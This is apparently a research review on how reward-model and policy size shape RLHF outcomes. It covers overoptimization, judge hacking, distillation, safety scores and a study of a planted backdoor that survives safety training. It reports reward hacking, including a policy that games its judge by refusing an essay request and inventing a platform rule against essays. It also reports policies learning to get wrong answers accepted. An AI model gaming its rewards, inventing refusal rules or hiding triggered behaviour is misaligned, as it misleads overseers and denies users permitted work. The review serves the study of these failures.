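With the 72B reward model, training was stable without any of these techniques. On Arena-Hard with style control, the policy scored 89.4 without them and 89.1 with them. However, this test used an 8B policy that started from a much higher score than AceReason-Nemotron did, so the policy may account for some of the extra stability.

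The comparison of four reward-model sizes used training settings that suited the 72B model, with no KL penalty and no limit on rewards. The smaller reward models might have come closer to the 72B model's results with settings chosen for them. Still, a reward model that works without special settings saves a lab the effort of finding them.

OpenAI found its 175B reward models less stable than its 6B ones when developing InstructGPT, which seems to conflict with NVIDIA's result. But OpenAI's difficulty was in training the reward model, which it also needed as the starting point for PPO's value model. NVIDIA finished training the 72B reward model before RLHF began and, with GRPO, needed no value model. NVIDIA's instability arose during RLHF, when the policy began to write responses that the 7B reward model scored badly. A large reward model could therefore be harder to train and still make policy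 training more stable. NVIDIA's 72B model was also less than half the size of OpenAI's and came from a much newer family.

NVIDIA's researchers attribute the 72B reward model's stability to better scoring of unfamiliar responses. Gao and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for why larger reward models withstand more optimization. Unfamiliar prompts sometimes made training collapse, so NVIDIA drew its RLHF prompts from the reward model's training data. It also left out maths prompts after finding they lowered the AIME score by 2 points.

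A better training method can sometimes replace a larger judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a penalty on steep gradients, which steers training toward solutions that are stable under small changes in the weights. On school maths, a 0.5B policy trained with the penalty against a 1.5B judge did as well as one trained without the penalty against a 4B judge. The runs took 84 and 88 minutes on the same eight GPUs, so the smaller judge saved almost no time. It would be more useful where memory is the limit.

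### NVIDIA's 8B and 14B policies

For the final models, NVIDIA used the 72B reward model to train two 8B policies and one 14B policy. One of the 8B policies always reasons before it answers, and the other can also answer directly. The table gives their Arena-Hard scores and also shows the gains on the Bradley–Terry scale.

| Policy | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Gain | Bradley–Terry gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
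| 8B, always reasons | 71.7 | 89.9 | 18.2 | 1.26 |
| 8B, two modes | 70.0 | 90.1 | 20.1 | 1.36 |
| 14B, always reasons | 76.9 | 93.1 | 16.2 | 1.40 |

The 14B policy gained the least in percentage points but slightly more than the others on the Bradley–Terry scale. These runs therefore don't show the benefit of RLHF shrinking as the policy grows, though the two sizes are close together. The reward model was also at least five times the size of each policy, whereas in the experiment by Hou and colleagues the largest policy was six times the size of the reward model.

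Even a 72B reward model did not prevent an alignment tax. On IFEval, which checks exact instructions such as a word limit, the two 8B policies lost about 21 points during RLHF and the 14B policy lost about 14. The reward model gave higher scores to responses with qualities that people like, which can conflict with strict limits. Further training with automatic checks more than recovered the loss. The researchers suggested that a large generative reward model might avoid the problem. NVIDIA used one with 235B parameters for the follow-up, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). It writes a comparison of two responses before scoring them.

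### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev and colleagues worked on short stories, which have no correct answer for a program to check. They took pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as better. They trained a 32B Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold judge, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

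The gold judge then labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and smaller Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters learned to reproduce its choices. Each size had an answer-only version, which learned by supervised training to name the better story directly, and a reasoning version, which learned by reinforcement learning to write out reasoning first. The reasoning version's reward depended only on whether the final choice was right.

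The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters. The researchers trained them with online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt, a judge picks one, and DPO trains the policy on that choice. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which its two verdicts cancelled out. They collected stories from the policy for testing every 10 steps, for about 460 steps.

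To compare all these versions of the policies, the researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The gold judge picked winners between stories from different versions, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned the wins and losses into ratings. If two versions have ratings $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability that the judge prefers a story from the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_1 - R_2)/400}}$$

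A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. About 174 Elo points equal one point on the ordinary Bradley–Terry scale. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and only if both come from the same judge and the same set of contestants.

The table gives the average rating of each run's five best versions:

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
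|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | About 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

Replacing the 4B policy's answer-only judge, also 4B, with a 14B one raised the policy's rating by 163 points, enough for the gold judge to prefer the new policy's stories 72% of the time. This is evidence against the old guess that a reward model needs only about as much capacity as the policy. Raychev and colleagues add that the result doesn't show that judging is harder than writing, since a parameter may not be equally useful for both tasks.

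The gains were less regular with reasoning judges. The policy trained with the 8B judge scored 51 points higher than the one trained with the 14B judge, equivalent to a 57% win rate. Each combination had only one training run, so chance could explain this reversal. It could also explain the 15-point difference between the two best combinations in the table, an 8B policy with a 4B judge (1,645) and a 4B policy with a 14B judge (1,630).

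Those two combinations scored almost the same, but they need different amounts of memory. By the 16-byte rule, the 8B policy, its reference copy and the 4B judge need about 152 GB before activations, while the 4B policy, its reference copy and the 14B judge need about 100 GB. After training, the lab no longer needs the judge, and the 4B policy costs less to run than the 8B policy. If human readers also rated the two combinations nearly equal, a lab that expected many users would have good reason to choose the smaller policy with the larger judge.

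### Why the fitted gains are not a rule for spending compute

Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula in which the rating rises by a fixed amount each time the policy or the judge doubles in size:

| Judge type | Policy doubles | Judge doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 points | 136 points |
| Reasoning | 119 points | 116 points |

The formula explains 95.2% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers reject using it to conclude that a lab with answer-only judges should spend any additional money on the policy, and their results support this objection.

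The formula has six coefficients fitted to only 16 combinations of policy and judge, all of which included a 4B policy, a 4B judge or both. No 8B policy was trained against a 14B judge, so the results don't show whether the gains from a larger policy and a larger judge add up. The formula also overestimates the gain from larger judges. It gives 136 points for moving from a 4B to an 8B answer-only judge, but the 4B policy gained 46. For a 14B judge, it gives 245 points, but the policy gained 163. Presumably, more of the fitted gain came from judges smaller than the policy.

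Doubling the size of the policy also takes more compute than doubling the size of an answer-only judge. Reasoning judges need more compute than answer-only judges because they write text for every comparison. With reasoning judges, a 4B policy and an 8B judge scored higher (1,488) than an 8B policy and a 4B judge (1,402), although both pairs have 12B parameters in total. With answer-only judges, the 8B policy and 4B judge scored higher.

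Training settings also mattered. The size comparisons all set DPO's constant $\beta$ to 0.02, and a different value might have changed the gains from size. In a separate comparison with its own ratings, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating by 765 points, more than any single doubling in size is likely to give.

### When larger policies reach their peak

With a 4B reasoning judge, larger policies reached their highest gold rating earlier. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130. The 8B policy still had the highest peak. Another comparison of 4B policies showed ordinary overoptimization between steps 320 and 460, when the rating from the reasoning judge used in training kept rising while the gold rating fell by about 300 points.

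This seems to conflict with the result from Gao and colleagues that 1.2B and 6B policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The two results use different measures, and a larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. But in Gao's experiment the larger policy's KL divergence grew more slowly, so it should have peaked after more steps. Raychev and colleagues could not resolve this because their surviving KL records were smoothed and incomplete. They also used DPO, while Gao and colleagues used PPO and best-of-N.

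The type of judge also affects when the policy peaks. With a 4B answer-only judge, the 8B policy did not peak until step 450. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may find the weaknesses of a reasoning judge sooner, but policy size alone does not make the peak come earlier.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found no steady trend either. They trained 7B, 14B and 32B policies to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. The gold reward, provided by three stronger models, peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, 200 for the 14B and 400 for the 32B. The 32B run ended at step 400, so that policy might have continued to improve.

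The Scale AI researchers also looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met. Early in training, all three stronger models rejected about 39% of them, and this share later rose by about 25 percentage points at every policy size. The larger policies gave better answers, but they exploited GPT-4o-mini at about the same rate as the 7B policy, much as in Gao's experiment.

### Reasoning judges and the choice of gold judge

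Reasoning judges agreed with Raychev's gold judge more often than answer-only judges of the same size, yet they trained worse policies in seven of eight comparisons. The average deficit of their policies at the peak was 126 Elo points. Training the judge for longer could also make the policy worse. A 4B reasoning judge trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than it did after more training, when it was 82.3% accurate.

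Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it scores. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7B to 14B parameters to imitate its scores, then used those judges to train three policies with 4B, 7B and 8B parameters.

Larger answer-only judges delayed overoptimization and generally raised the peak gold score, but every policy trained against an answer-only judge had overoptimized badly by the end of training, even with the 14B judge. With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B answer-only judge did (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect), but the 8B Llama policy scored far higher when trained against the 4B reasoning judge.

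The Llama policy earned those scores by cheating. Asked for an essay on which habits to change to succeed, it refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal. Although the gold judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, it rewarded this trick, even after the researchers had rewritten its instructions to rule it out. GPT-4.1 also rewarded it as the judge in a newer version of Arena-Hard, where the policy scored about 90% on creative writing and beat Gemini 2.5.

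The two studies trained their reasoning judges differently. Raychev and colleagues rewarded only the final choice, while Liu, Yu and colleagues first trained their judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu, Yu and colleagues skipped that step, their reasoning judges also led to overoptimization, so the disagreement may be more about how to train a reasoning judge than whether it should reason.

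*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared two 7B reward models, one trained on people's written feedback and the other only on the final verdicts. A 7B policy trained against the first did better by an average of 12.9 percentage points, as judged by four strong language models. Because the reward models were the same size, the difference came from what they had learned.

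The studies may also disagree because they used different kinds of gold judge. Answer-only judges won in Raychev's study, where the gold judge gave only answers, and reasoning judges won in Liu's, where the gold judge reasoned. A judge that works like the gold judge may share its blind spots, in which case a policy that learns to exploit the judge will also score well with the gold judge.

Raychev and colleagues tried a second judge, a 235B Qwen3 model, on 80 pairs of stories. It preferred the policy trained against an answer-only judge in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a margin of error of about 11 points), so the check neither confirms nor contradicts the main result. The check compared only the two types of judge and didn't test whether larger judges or larger policies really produce better stories. Every model in the study came from the Qwen3 family, and no people read the policies' stories. The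 researchers examined one highly rated policy and found that 94% of its stories had the same opening line.

Reasoning also increases the compute a large judge needs. Scoring took only about 7% of the time in the PPO runs that Hu and colleagues measured. Liu's 8B reasoning judge generated an average of 982 tokens for each response it scored, and hosting the reasoning judges took as many GPUs as training the policy. Versions that generated 43 or 200 tokens used less compute but were less accurate, and generally trained weaker policies. A lab using a reasoning judge therefore has to choose the length of the judge's output as well as its size.

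### How far the gains continue

*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* offers a close parallel to NVIDIA's experiment on a different task. In this 2026 paper, researchers trained a 7B model to answer questions about images and to decide when to use tools. Their reward models were the same four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, used without NVIDIA's preference training. The table shows accuracy on three tests:

| Reward model | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | V* |
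|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 69.6 | 63.0 | 69.1 |
| 7B | 73.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 |
| 14B | 75.1 | 72.1 | 85.9 |
| 32B | 76.0 | 73.3 | 88.0 |
| 72B | 76.9 | 74.0 | 90.1 |

Larger reward models gave better results throughout, but going from 7B to 14B added more on every test than going from 14B to 72B. For most purposes, a 14B or 32B reward model would have been nearly as good as the 72B model. Zhu and colleagues had also found steady gains from larger CodeScaler reward models, but they tested none larger than the policy.

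*RANGER* (2026) describes an agent that searches through linked information, with a Mistral model judging the paths it finds. With an 8B judge, the agent performed worse than the baseline method. A 24B judge improved it a lot, and a 128B judge improved it only slightly more. The smallest judge gave the highest rewards and the largest gave the lowest, which suggests that the 8B judge was rewarding poor results. However, the three judges came from different Mistral releases, so size was not the only difference.

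These experiments leave open whether a judge needs to be large in absolute terms or relative to the policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate these two possibilities on school maths problems. Wang trained 0.5B and 1.5B policies with GRPO, using ordinary chat models as judges. The judge saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and estimated whether the solution was right.

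Wang measured how much more willing the judge became to accept wrong answers during training. On this scale, 0 means no more than at the start and 1 means that it accepts every wrong answer. The results late in training were:

| Judge | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 | – |

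Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges were much harder to fool. Across families, size predicted this poorly, since the three judges with 7B or 8B parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

The ratio of judge size to policy size was also a poor predictor of how long a judge held out. The 3B judge was 6.3 times the size of its 0.5B policy, while the 7B judge was 4.9 times the size of its 1.5B policy. Yet the 3B judge reached a score of 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the 7B judge. With only 12 pairings of policy and judge, Wang could not formally rule out an effect of the ratio. The judge was smaller than the policy in only one of those pairings.

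Even the 7B judge accepted some plain mistakes. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1.

No judge detectably improved the policies' accuracy on new problems. When Wang rewarded the 1.5B policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it had room to improve. However, his judges had no training for the task and did not reason before answering, and he used no KL penalty to restrain the policy. NVIDIA's 7B reward model had been trained on preferences, but the policy trained with it still needed extra techniques to avoid early collapse.

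## 2023–2026: Whether a small policy can match a large one

A larger judge can improve a small policy, but the small policy may still perform worse than a large one. In October 2023, a 7B model seemed to have caught up with a 70B one. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face (2023) reported that their chat model outscored Llama 2 Chat 70B, then the best open model trained with RLHF, on a conversation test.

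### Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat

Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then trained it with DPO on 64,000 prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they treated the highest-rated response as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. They used no human labels, and a training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

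| Test | Zephyr 7B | Llama 2 Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (GPT-4 rates a conversation from 1 to 10) | 7.34 | 6.86 |
| AlpacaEval (how often GPT-4 prefers the model to an older OpenAI model) | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57.4 | 44.9 |
| ARC (school science) | 62.0 | 67.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.4 | 69.8 |

Zephyr won on MT-Bench, and the AlpacaEval difference was within the margin of error. It did worse on tests of knowledge, and was much worse than proprietary models at maths and coding. Some 70B models that had also learned from stronger models beat it on chat, including WizardLM 70B, which scored 7.71 on MT-Bench. Tunstall and colleagues did not test whether Zephyr refused harmful requests.

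The comparison also mixes size with other differences. Zephyr's base model, Mistral 7B, was newer and matched the 34B Llama on many benchmarks. GPT-4 graded the two chat tests and also supplied the preferences Zephyr was trained on, which gave Zephyr an advantage. Zephyr's high AlpacaEval score also depended on a weak opponent. A later version of the test used GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, and *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) reports a win rate for Zephyr of 11.0%, or 13.2% after correcting for length.

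Zephyr's results show why "as well aligned" is too vague to test. The phrase can mean writing in a style people like, following instructions, getting facts right, refusing harmful requests, or continuing to refuse when someone attacks the model. A small policy might match a large one on some of these but not others.

### Combining the tuning of one size with the knowledge of another

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, found a way to separate what a model gains from pretraining at a given size from what it gains from fine-tuning at that size. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, builds on the result behind DPO, in which the tuned policy equals the starting policy multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. Dividing a tuned model's probabilities by those of its own base model recovers that factor.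 The researchers then apply it to a base model of a different size:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{large}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}$$

In practice they do this one token at a time, because nobody can sum over every possible response. One of their examples asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. With invented probabilities for three possible answers, the calculation is:

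| Answer | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 50% | 5% | 0.1 | 50% | 5% |
| Paris | 25% | 47.5% | 1.9 | 45% | 85.5% |
| Beijing | 25% | 47.5% | 1.9 | 5% | 9.5% |

The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but it can't identify the right one. The large base model can identify the place as Paris but is as likely to answer with the year, so combining the two models gives the right answer.

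Mitchell and colleagues combined models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with small models of 7B and large ones of up to 180B. Combining a large base model with small-scale tuning mostly improved factual accuracy, and closed nearly 70% of the gap between the small and large tuned models. Combining a small base model with large-scale tuning mostly improved helpfulness.

GPT-4 judged both qualities. It agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether a response contained any factual error, but when the researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77% of them. Only the Llama 2 chat models had been through RLHF. The tuned models in the other two families had only supervised fine-tuning, so the finding concerns fine-tuning in general.

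The method still requires the large base model to process every token, so it does not make a small policy sufficient. It does suggest that a small policy should struggle most with facts it never learned, because better tuning can make the policy more helpful but does much less to supply those facts.

### Why small models often learn from large ones

Many recent small models get their alignment partly through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs or token probabilities of a larger one. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training its largest models (32B and 235B parameters) in four stages, including reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into six smaller models (0.6B to 30B).

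The distillation has two phases. In the first, off-policy phase, the student learns to imitate responses that the teachers generated. In the second, on-policy phase, the student generates its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student is therefore corrected in the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning by starting both from the same 8B model, which had already completed the first phase:

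| Test | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU-hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

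Distillation did better on every test with a tenth of the compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this efficiency to the amount of feedback. Reinforcement learning gives a 2,000-token response one reward, while distillation gives the student a target for each token.

The 1,800 GPU-hours presumably don't include the compute used to train the teacher. Alibaba could spread that compute over six students and wanted the large models anyway, but a lab that needs only one small model would save much less unless it can use someone else's teacher. The experiment also used only maths and programming prompts, so it doesn't show that distillation would beat RLHF at teaching human preferences.

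Alibaba reused the two phases for the smaller models in its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Later research has mostly used similar teacher-student pairs and tasks. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes maths experiments that distill a 30B Qwen3 model into 1.7B and 4B students, aiming for better results than ordinary distillation. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) trains a 1.7B student from a 4B teacher on maths, code and instruction following.

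The teacher can also be a combination of models. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds one from an 8B model and two 4B models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. As in emulated fine-tuning, the small pair supplies the change in behaviour. Each training step took 1,043 seconds, compared with 868 for distillation from a single 4B teacher. A lab could use such a method to run reinforcement learning only on a small model and pass the benefit to a larger one.

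Distillation can also transfer a skill while losing alignment. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen3 report and *aiXamine* (2026), a safety evaluation of 121 models, both include this version and Meta's ordinary chat model of the same size:

| Test | Meta's chat model | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.8 | 89.1 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 75.0 | 59.0 |
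| Chat quality (Arena-Hard) | 30.1 | 17.6 |
| Safety | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Accuracy on deliberately altered inputs | 56.9 | 2.6 |

*aiXamine* attributes the collapse in the last row to purely off-policy distillation, in which the student never gets corrections on its own responses. However, an 8B Qwen3 model distilled from R1 scored 65.6 on the same test, so off-policy distillation doesn't always have this effect. On-policy distillation normally requires the student and teacher to use the same token vocabulary, so a lab often needs a large teacher from the same family as its small model.

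### Preferred style and following instructions

The Qwen3 models allow a comparison within one family. A program scores IFEval, while a language model judges Arena-Hard and the creative writing test. With written reasoning turned on, the scores were:

| Qwen3 model | IFEval | Arena-Hard | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 59.2 | 8.5 | 30.6 |
| 1.7B | 72.5 | 43.1 | 48.0 |
| 4B | 81.9 | 76.6 | 61.1 |
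| 8B | 85.0 | 85.8 | 75.0 |
| 14B | 85.4 | 91.7 | 80.3 |
| 32B | 85.0 | 93.8 | 81.0 |
| 235B | 83.4 | 95.6 | 84.6 |

An 8B model follows exact instructions as well as the 32B and 235B models. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.6 on the same test, so there was room for higher scores. On Arena-Hard, quality keeps rising with size. If Arena-Hard scores behave like Bradley–Terry win rates, the judge would prefer the 235B model to the 8B one about 78% of the time. The gap between 8B and 14B is also larger than it looks, at about 0.6 points on the Bradley–Terry scale.

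The models up to 14B learned from the larger ones, so the table shows what small policies can do with help from a large teacher. It is weak evidence of how well they would have done with RLHF alone.

*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, September 2026) compares preference training at two model sizes more directly. The researchers trained agents to ask search questions that uncover the evidence needed for a task. They paused a run, tried eight alternative questions from the same point, and continued the run after each. The question that led to the required evidence sooner usually counted as preferred, and they trained the model on these preferences with DPO.

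The researchers then measured how much the training had improved each model's accuracy at ranking pairs of questions. The gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals, were:

| Model | All pairs | Pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.3 (1.2 to 7.4) | 5.9 (1.7 to 9.6) |
| 32B | 3.1 (0.1 to 6.3) | 0.9 (−2.9 to 4.4) |

The 32B model gained no more than the 8B one, and its gain mostly disappeared when the two questions being compared were about equally long. This fits the 2024 report by Hou and colleagues that larger policies gain less, but the intervals overlap and Levy and colleagues did not test the two sizes against each other. Even if the 32B model gained less, it may not have finished behind the 8B one. The preferences were based on what each question retrieved, and two people who judged which of two questions was better agreed only 68% of the time.

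When both models asked the same number of questions, the trained 8B model also found more of the required evidence than a 120B model on two of three benchmarks, including the one with the longest chains of evidence (84.8% against 77.8%). The 120B model was only prompted, so this comparison has the same limitation as the 1.3B InstructGPT result.

### Factual accuracy

Small policies fall furthest behind large ones on factual accuracy. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the individual claims in long responses from Qwen3 models. The table shows the share of claims that were supported, and the estimated share that were unsupported at the start and end of a response. The last column applies his estimate of the relative increase to the unsupported share at the start.

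| Qwen3 model | Supported overall | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 37.1% | 63.0% | 72% |
| 1.7B | 51.7% | 38.3% | 57% |
| 4B | 59.3% | 26.5% | 49% |
| 8B | 65.0% | 21.2% | 42% |
| 14B | 68.7% | 18.7% | 34% |
| 32B | 75.2% | 11.1% | 28% |

The 32B model that Chakrabarti tested starts a response with far fewer errors and still makes fewer than the 8B model at the end, so a user would get more accurate answers from the larger model. Chakrabarti nonetheless concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because their error rate rises by a larger proportion within a response. It rises by 153% for the 32B model, compared with 14% for the 0.6B model. This does suggest that a test using only short answers would overstate how accurate a large model is in long ones.

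Size helped less consistently on Chakrabarti's other two tests, where the 14B model did slightly better than the 32B one. On the test he reports in most detail, accuracy also rose with size in the Llama and OLMo families.

A document can supply the missing facts, and then training matters more. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports how often models invented answers to questions about things that did not exist. With documents of about 32,000 tokens and each model's best settings, the rates were:

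| Family | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 27.5% (8B) | 20.6% (14B) | 21.0% (32B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40.0% (8B) | 49.5% (70B) | 26.5% (405B) |

The original Qwen3 4B invented answers 57.4% of the time, but a version released a few months later did so 25.3% of the time, less often than the 8B model. The better training reduced the rate by more than any increase in size shown in the table. A small policy that works only from supplied documents may therefore come close to a large one, though it would still fall behind when it has to rely on memory.

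### Refusals and resistance to attack

Small models are often no worse than large ones at avoiding harmful responses. The *aiXamine* evaluation gives these scores, where higher is better:

| Model | Safety | Answers harmless requests | Resists jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 94.8 | 69.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 96.3 | 72.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 85.2 | 78.5 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.6 | 78.7 | 98.8 |
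| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.6 | 79.6 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 93.8 | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.2 | 90.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.8 | 93.1 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.7 | 94.6 | 48.0 |

The smallest models have the highest safety scores in both families, but they also refuse more harmless requests. The safety score includes tests of toxic language and content moderation, where Qwen3.5 did relatively poorly. The drop in Qwen3.5's safety score between 2B and 4B may therefore have little to do with refusals.

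Average scores across *aiXamine*'s nine areas rose quickly with model size up to about 4B parameters and slowly after that. Qwen3.5 scored 59.0 at 0.8B, 73.4 at 4B and 76.3 at 27B. The researchers conclude that above roughly 4B, how a model is aligned matters more than its size. The results for jailbreak resistance support this. The 4B Qwen3.5 model scored 98.6, about twice as high as Llama 3.3 70B (47.8) or any Gemma 3 model above 1B.

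Other evaluations give less favourable results for large models. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe responses in the Gemma 3 family rose from 6.2% at 1B to 8.6% at 4B and 15.6% at 12B, then fell to 14.5% at 27B. When a prompt asked how to exploit a teammate's fear of letting others down, the 1B model refused. The 27B model gave a strong disclaimer, then step-by-step instructions that included lines to say.

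*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared how often attacks succeeded against different models and found no general relationship with size. Safety got worse with size in the Qwen and Llama families but better in Gemma. The Gemma trend rests on just two models, apparently the 12B and 27B ones. *SSP-Bench* also found the 27B model slightly safer than the 12B one, so the apparent contradiction between the two papers may not be real.

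All these comparisons use finished models, whose makers may have trained each size differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) controls for this better by training Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B on the same safety data. After ordinary DPO, larger models were much more likely to give harmful responses. When the researchers introduced the data in stages, the harmful-response rate on unfamiliar prompts was between 2% and 8% at every size. The staged method reduced that rate by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7B, 13 at 4B and 29 at 8B.

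Each size had only one training run, but the differences at 4B and 8B are large. They suggest a training method that works for a small policy can fail on a larger one. A lab that finds its large model less safe than its small one should check the method before concluding that size is the cause.

### What judges and benchmarks can miss

The case for small models often relies on chat scores, which can reward style. *The Mamba in the Llama* describes a modified version of Zephyr that scored 7.31 on MT-Bench, almost the same as the original's 7.34. On the later version of AlpacaEval, with the length correction, the modified model scored 20.7% and the original 13.2%. Two 7B models can therefore look equal or clearly different depending on the test. The chat score was even more misleading for the 8B policy that learned to cheat in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

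However, style doesn't always favour the small model. In the Qwen3 results, larger models had a bigger advantage on the tests judged by a language model than on the test checked by a program. A fairer comparison would control for length and formatting, use a judge that supplied none of the training preferences, and have people check some of the results.

Rare failures are harder to compare. Suppose a small policy gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000 and a large one to one in 10,000. On a benchmark of 500 prompts, there is a 58% chance that neither fails and both get a perfect score. In a million conversations, the small policy would fail about 1,000 times and the large one about 100. The safety tests in *aiXamine* have between 100 and 1,000 prompts each, too few to detect such a difference.

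An average can also hide frequent failures in one category. *aiXamine* split the jailbreak tests by type of attack and found that the gap between a model's best and worst categories averaged 47 points. A small policy with the same average as a large one could still be much weaker against one kind of attack.

Canale tested the problem with a hidden failure he had planted. He first measured how much compute it took to bring Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters, to a fixed target. For false answers, the compute needed hardly changed with size. For risky attitudes the models expressed, it grew roughly with the square root of size, so the 72B model needed about 11 times as much as the 0.5B one. On both of these measured failures, larger models needed less compute relative to their size.

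He then gave the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. When safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour. Without the trigger, safety training failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes. A benchmark whose prompts never contained the trigger would not have revealed the failure at any model size.
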